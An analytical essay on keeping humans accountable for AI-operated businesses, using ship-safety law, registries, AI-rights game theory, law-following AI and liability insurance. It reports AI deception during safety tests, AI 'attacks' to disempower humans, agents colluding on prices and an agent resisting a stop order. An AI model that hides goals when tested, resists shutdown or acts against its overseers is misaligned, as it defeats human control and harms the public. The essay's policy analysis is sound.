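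A safety code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, became mandatory in 1998. It requires every shipping company to have a "designated person ashore" with direct access to its highest management. This person monitors safety on each ship and makes sure the crew gets enough support from the company.

The code's effect on safety is hard to judge. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024) notes that the world lost about 200 ships a year three decades ago and only 26 in 2023. But reported serious casualties, such as collisions and engine failures, rose by 6% between 2014 and 2023. Ships and navigation equipment have also improved since the 1990s, and most earlier studies couldn't isolate the effect of the code.

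Evidence about the designated person suggests that in at least some shipping companies the role exists on paper but has little influence in practice. The role accounted for only 0.9% of the problems auditors recorded when checking shipping companies. Yet interviewees worried about these people's workload, training and authority, and one seafarer called the job "relatively toothless". Only seven seafarers in the survey raised such complaints, so the survey doesn't show how common the problem is. But auditors may also miss it, because a person's influence is hard to inspect.

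IMO's study also describes how shipowners can get around the code's division of responsibility. An owner can hire a management company to take formal responsibility for safety, while the owner keeps control of the ship's budget. The manager's designated person may then ask for spare parts that the manager can't afford. The foreign owner of an AI-operated business could similarly hire a local firm to supply the accountable human while its AI agent kept control of the money. A statute could prevent this by requiring that the human be able to stop the agent's sales in that country.

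### Ships that leave the system

Some shipowners avoid real registries altogether. The IMO has identified 587 ships flying false flags (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). In November, the United States sanctioned people accused of running fraudulent registries for tankers carrying Iranian oil (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Targets Fraudulent Ship Registries Used by Iran’s Shadow Fleet*).

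Physical enforcement has reduced false flagging. European authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in the first half of 2026. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) reports that the number of false-flagged ships in the fleet carrying Russian oil fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June. But more sanctioned ships sought protection under Russia's flag. AI-run companies might also find a government willing to protect them, and officials can't board a company that exists only as software on foreign computers. Both problems support the argument for letting AICs form in Delaware, if Delaware's rules are worth enforcing.

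### Rules that spread from large markets

Large customers can push companies to meet higher standards. Many oil companies don't trust the certificates that ships receive under the safety code, so they set their own standards for the tankers they hire. IMO's study cites research suggesting that some shipping companies now exceed the legal requirements because of this pressure, though ships with less demanding customers don't face it.

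Governments of large markets can have the same effect. In 2022 the EU required phones sold there to use the USB-C charging port from the end of 2024. Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C in 2023 and did so worldwide because making one model is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the Brussels effect.

A requirement for an accountable human might not spread so easily, because companies are much easier to divide than phones. The charger retailer could set up an Irish subsidiary with an attentive human director to serve EU customers, and let its agent serve everyone else unsupervised. Running a second copy of the agent with looser limits would cost little. An EU rule could still protect Europeans, but it wouldn't put a human in charge of the whole business.

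### Where a government can still insist on a person

A ship has to dock somewhere. An AI-operated business has fewer such needs, but most businesses that sell to the public have some.

Most consumer businesses need card payments. A government can require banks and payment companies to refuse a foreign business that has no accountable human, even if the business has no local office. But a marketplace or payment intermediary may collect money in its own name for thousands of sellers, so the rule would have to cover those sellers too. The rule also wouldn't reach a business paid in cryptocurrency.

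Hosting gives a government a way to punish a company that ignores the rule. A court can order a host to take down a website, as in the Ooki case, and American courts can seize any address ending in .com because the firm that runs the .com registry is in Virginia. But an AI agent could put up the same site at a new address within minutes. A takedown hurts the business more if its customers know the old address and it relies on search engines or app stores, which can also remove it.

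Under existing EU tax rules, a seller from outside the EU that uses the simplified scheme for small parcels must usually appoint an intermediary in the EU, who is liable for the tax. The intermediary can be a company, and it has no reason to check whether the seller's chargers overheat. EU product law separately requires somebody in the EU to take on certain safety duties before a charger goes on sale, but this can also be a company, such as the warehouse firm that ships it. Checking at the border is difficult because about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024.

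Property is the hardest thing for a company to move. Since 2022 Britain has required foreign companies that own land there to register the people who ultimately own or control them. A company that doesn't comply commits an offence and generally can't sell the land. The rule covers leases only if they last more than seven years, so a foreign company with only a three-year shop lease like Andon Market's wouldn't have to register. A government could extend the rule to shorter leases and require companies to name an accountable human as well as an owner, but a business that rents computing power abroad and sells only digital services would have no lease to register.

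## Making the AI company or its developer answerable instead

A government that can't keep a human in charge of an AI-operated business could hold someone or something else answerable for the harm the business does. Legal scholars have proposed making the AI system itself pay, designing it to refuse illegal orders, and making developers and users liable whether or not a register names a responsible person. Most of these proposals would do more to compensate victims or prevent crimes than to keep people deciding what the business is for.

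### AI systems with something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting capable AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who damage them, as companies can. The argument concerns systems that are roughly as capable as people, plan ahead, and pursue goals that partly conflict with their owners'. Such a system needn't be conscious, as long as it responds to incentives.

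At present an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at any time. Salib and Goldstein expect owners to do so whenever a replacement would serve them better. A capable system would foresee this, so a threatened penalty would add little to what it already stood to lose. On this reasoning, legislators have to give AI systems something that a court can take away before imposing duties on them.

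The argument rests on a game between humans and an AI, in which each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack means switching the AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely, and an AI attack means permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
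| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other attacks, a player gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the other holds back, a player gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

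Banning people from deleting AI systems would not reliably solve the problem. Under such a ban, people might still make an AI work mostly for them, leaving it 1,500 and keeping 3,500. The AI would accept that because fighting would get it only 1,000. But if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 to keep it from fighting, and so keep less than 2,999 themselves. They could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so no division would satisfy both sides.

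Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If courts enforce the bargain, each side gains 3 from an exchange, and they can trade again. After 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking. Property rights let the AI keep its earnings, and the right to sue stops people from extorting those earnings. Fines and trading bans also begin to deter an AI once it has savings and customers to lose.

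The calculation leaves out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but that isn't always true with their numbers. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series totals only 3,000 (3 ÷ 0.001). A 0.1% chance after each exchange that trading stops for good has the same effect. Exchanges worth 30 instead of 3 would restore the result, so peace depends on both how valuable the trade is and how long it lasts.

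Even with valuable trade, an AI that expects an attack does better by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein accept that their solution depends on trust, and suggest granting rights early, while AI systems are weak, to show that people mean to cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the original conflict as this trust problem, with one peaceful outcome and one violent one. If that model is right, peace is possible without AI rights, though rights might still build trust.

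Rights granted to AI early might be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to override those rights after a serious attack. This reassures people, but it also weakens the promise, because an AI has less reason to rely on rights that people can easily cancel.

A more basic objection is that an AI might stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing time for something more valuable. They concede that this argument fails if AI systems run short of something people also need to survive, such as energy, because supporting people would then cost more than their work was worth.

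Because rights might also help an AI become rich enough to overpower people, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to them. An AI would not be allowed to spend its money on weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might also have to log how it used its computing power. Somebody would have to check those logs, so even this proposal relies on human attention.

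If Luna had these rights, a customer hurt by a faulty candle could sue Luna and collect from its savings. But Luna could also spend its profits on its own goals and perhaps own the shop outright, whereas the A-corp would keep human owners. Several American states would have to repeal their bans on AI personhood before Luna could own anything.

### Responsibilities assigned piece by piece

A legislature could make an AI agent answerable without giving it so many rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. An agent might be able to make contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it was conscious.

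Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is the arrest of ships. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner died. Leibo and colleagues would let a court take the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

Some writers have considered requiring every AI system to have a responsible human or company and found this insufficient, because the owner might die, hide, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's decision. These are good reasons to have a way to deal with agents that have no owner, but they don't show that requiring an accountable human is useless for businesses whose owners can be found.

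Leibo and colleagues suggest paying for damage from a "digital peculium", which would be registered capital or insurance for each agent. In Roman law, a peculium was a separate fund that a slaveholder could give an enslaved person for trading, and the slaveholder's liability stopped at the value of the fund. The size of the digital fund matters as much as the minimum capital in Delaware's draft, because it would also cap what the owner could owe.

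Software is also harder to arrest than a ship because it can copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues propose that registries record which agents created which, so that a new copy could inherit the original's bad reputation. They also worry that poor people might sell their identity credentials to AI agents that would use them to escape penalties, much as nominees now rent out their names.

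*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that nobody be able to take these away. This would make seizure even harder. A court could fine such an AI but couldn't remove it from the computers it ran on.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

An AI agent could have legal duties without having rights. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their owners tell them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it looks too risky. If the owner of the charger shop ordered complaints deleted before an inspection, a law-following agent would refuse, while a henchman would delete them if it thought it was unlikely to get caught.

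The proposal has become more practical because AI models can now read and apply laws in ordinary language, so programmers no longer have to translate each rule into code. It also has a basis in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that human agents must still obey the law themselves, which stops the people they work for from profiting by passing harm on to others.

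In a business run by AI, such an agent could partly replace the check that human employees provide, because an owner whose agent refused a criminal order would have to look for another way to carry it out. A general duty to obey the law might also have prevented the false murder tip in Philadelphia, since knowingly giving the police false information about a crime is generally illegal.

Laws written for people may not fit software, though. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act can be harmless when a person does it but damaging when AI agents do it at great speed or scale. For example, a shopkeeper who checks a rival's prices once a week does no harm, but thousands of agents that match one another's prices every second might keep prices high without making the agreement that price-fixing law usually requires. Legislators can write new rules for such cases,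 but agents may find the gaps in the law before legislators close them.

Testing is another difficulty, since a system might obey the law only during tests. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models hid unwanted goals during safety tests. An imperfect agent could still prevent many ordinary crimes, and O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as an addition to owners' liability.

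Some proponents of law-following AI would require anyone deploying an agent in certain high-stakes settings to show beforehand that it follows the law, a kind of licence for software. They think the case is strongest for agents doing government work and are unsure about other uses, so a similar requirement for shops would go beyond what they recommend. They also haven't settled which laws an agent should obey or how much legal risk it may take. More than forty scholars discussed these questions at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) doesn't try to present a consensus.

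Even an AI agent that followed every law could pursue a business plan that no person had chosen, and its company could still have accidents it can't pay for.

### California's rule for developers and users

California has taken a simpler approach with AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which stops developers and users from defending a civil lawsuit by arguing that an AI acted on its own. Assemblymember Krell's office describes the rule as a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

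The argument might have worked because the law sometimes excuses a careless person when an independent event comes between the carelessness and the injury. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, defendants could have tried to present an AI's decision as such an event. The ban covers claims based on carelessness as well as claims for defective products.

AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. Suppose an agent working for the charger shop ignores complaints and a charger burns down a flat. The shop can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It may still argue that the charger didn't start the fire, or that a careful shop could not have foreseen what happened. That last argument may closely resemble the one the law forbids, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

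The law firm Baker Botts describes the principle as moving accountability from the computer to those who built, modified or deployed it. This spreads responsibility more fairly than a rule that always fines the named person, because a victim can also sue the developer whose mistake caused the accident. But it doesn't remove limited liability, since an owner might argue that the company, not the owner, used the agent.

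### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

A legislature could go further and impose strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm without proof of carelessness. This suits AI agents because a victim may not be able to find out why an agent acted as it did, let alone show what a careful owner would have done differently. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, with punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation.

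The law could make developers pay for accidents their agents cause. Developers understand their models best, can correct a fault for every customer at once, and often have more money than a small shop. But a developer can't see everything its customers do, and if it had to pay for every accident, it might decide which businesses its agents may run. A sensible division would make developers pay for defects in the model and companies pay for how they use it. Finding out which of them caused an accident could still be expensive, so a victim should be able to collect from either and leave them to settle afterwards who owes what.

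Strict liability alone does little to deter a company with few assets, just as fines do little to deter a nominee with few assets. Suppose an AI-operated shop has $50,000 and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. Better testing would cut the chance to one in 5,000. This would prevent $800 of expected harm a year but save the shop only $40 in expected losses, because the shop can't lose more than its $50,000. If the testing costs $300 a year, the shop won't do it.

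Compulsory insurance for the full $1 million changes this. An insurer would expect to pay out $1,000 a year for a shop without the tests and $200 for one with them. If premiums reflect that difference, the shop saves $800 by spending $300, but the insurer must be able to check that the shop ran the tests. If every shop pays the same premium, careful owners gain nothing, and insurance may make them less careful by protecting the $50,000 they would otherwise lose.

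Insurers would also find it hard to price coverage for AI agents because there are few past claims to study and thousands of shops may run on the same model. A flaw in a popular model could make many insured shops sell dangerous products in the same week, whereas a car insurer can rely on most customers not crashing on the same day. Governments could limit the risk with a shared fund. The United States does this for nuclear accidents: plant operators carry private insurance and pay into a common pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. But if the fund's payouts were capped, victims or taxpayers would bear the worst losses.

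### Keeping responsibility with humans

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told scientists at the Vatican that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Quoting his encyclical, he also said that AI systems do not know from within what responsibility means. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads.

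The argument has a moral premise, that only someone who can understand responsibility should bear it, and a practical one, that holding a machine responsible lets the people behind it avoid accountability. The practical premise doesn't depend on religious belief or any view about consciousness.

An ordinary company acts through people whom a court can question and sometimes punish, which weakens the critics' reply that companies are already faceless and victims still benefit from being able to sue them. A company run by AI agents may have no such people. Making the software a legal person as well would then leave the victim with two defendants that can't explain themselves as a human witness can.

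An agent with no owner is the harder case. Salib and Goldstein argue that rules designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AI systems operate without oversight. A defender of human responsibility could answer that courts should shut such agents down and use the agents' money to pay victims, without making the agents legal persons. The arrest of ships may support this answer, since proceedings against a thing actually settle humans' legal relations to it, as O'Keefe and colleagues note.

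*Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces and endorses a speech in which the Pope asked for human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He did not propose a rule for company law, and his request would not cover ordinary business decisions such as ordering candles. He also called for independent oversight and appropriate remedies for harm. Insurance could supply some of those remedies without making any AI system a legal person.

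### Combining these approaches with a required human

The table compares what each approach would add by itself.

| Approach | Who compensates victims | Who can stop the business | Whom it deters | Do people choose the aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rights | The AI, from its own property | Courts and regulators | The AI, if it values what it could lose | Less and less, if AI systems own businesses |
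| Assigned duties and a registered fund | The fund, up to its limit | A court or registry | The agent, and whoever supplied the money | Not if the agent has no owner |
| Law-following AI | Nobody new | Nobody new, but the agent refuses illegal acts | Owners who planned to use it for crimes | Only if a person gives the instructions |
| AB 316 | Developers or users who lose in court | Courts, through existing powers | Developers and users with assets | Not required |
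| Strict liability with insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | A regulator, if cover is a condition of trading | Owners and developers, through premiums | Not required |
| Accountable human | The company, and sometimes the human | The human | The human | Yes |

Strict liability and insurance work well alongside an accountable human. The insurer can pay far more than most individuals could, while the human can withdraw a product before it harms anyone. An insurer that inspects the business can also ask a founder without colleagues the awkward questions that no one else asks. The policy should compensate victims but not cover the human's own fines, because covering them would remove the personal stake that makes the human careful. AB 316 also complements an accountable human, because it lets victims pursue claims against the developer and the company, so one person doesn't have to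 bear every loss.

A law-following agent could help a human supervisor by refusing some illegal acts before they reach her. The statute would have to make clear that the agent may refuse an order to do something but never an order to stop. Otherwise an agent that misread the law could keep a dangerous business running against the wishes of the one person responsible for it.

AI rights conflict more directly with the requirement, because a working stop button gives the human some of the control that counts as an attack in Salib and Goldstein's game. Legislators could reduce the conflict by separating the business from the agent. The accountable human could halt trading immediately, but anyone who wanted to delete the agent or take its savings would need a court's permission. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests a similar compromise, in which due process and a balancing of rights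 make AI rights compatible with safety.

That compromise doesn't settle who chooses the business's aims. An AI agent that owns a shop might want to spend its profits on computing power. If the accountable human can overrule the agent on anything, its property rights are worth very little, so it has little to lose. Without that power, the human would be answerable for a business whose aims the agent chooses.
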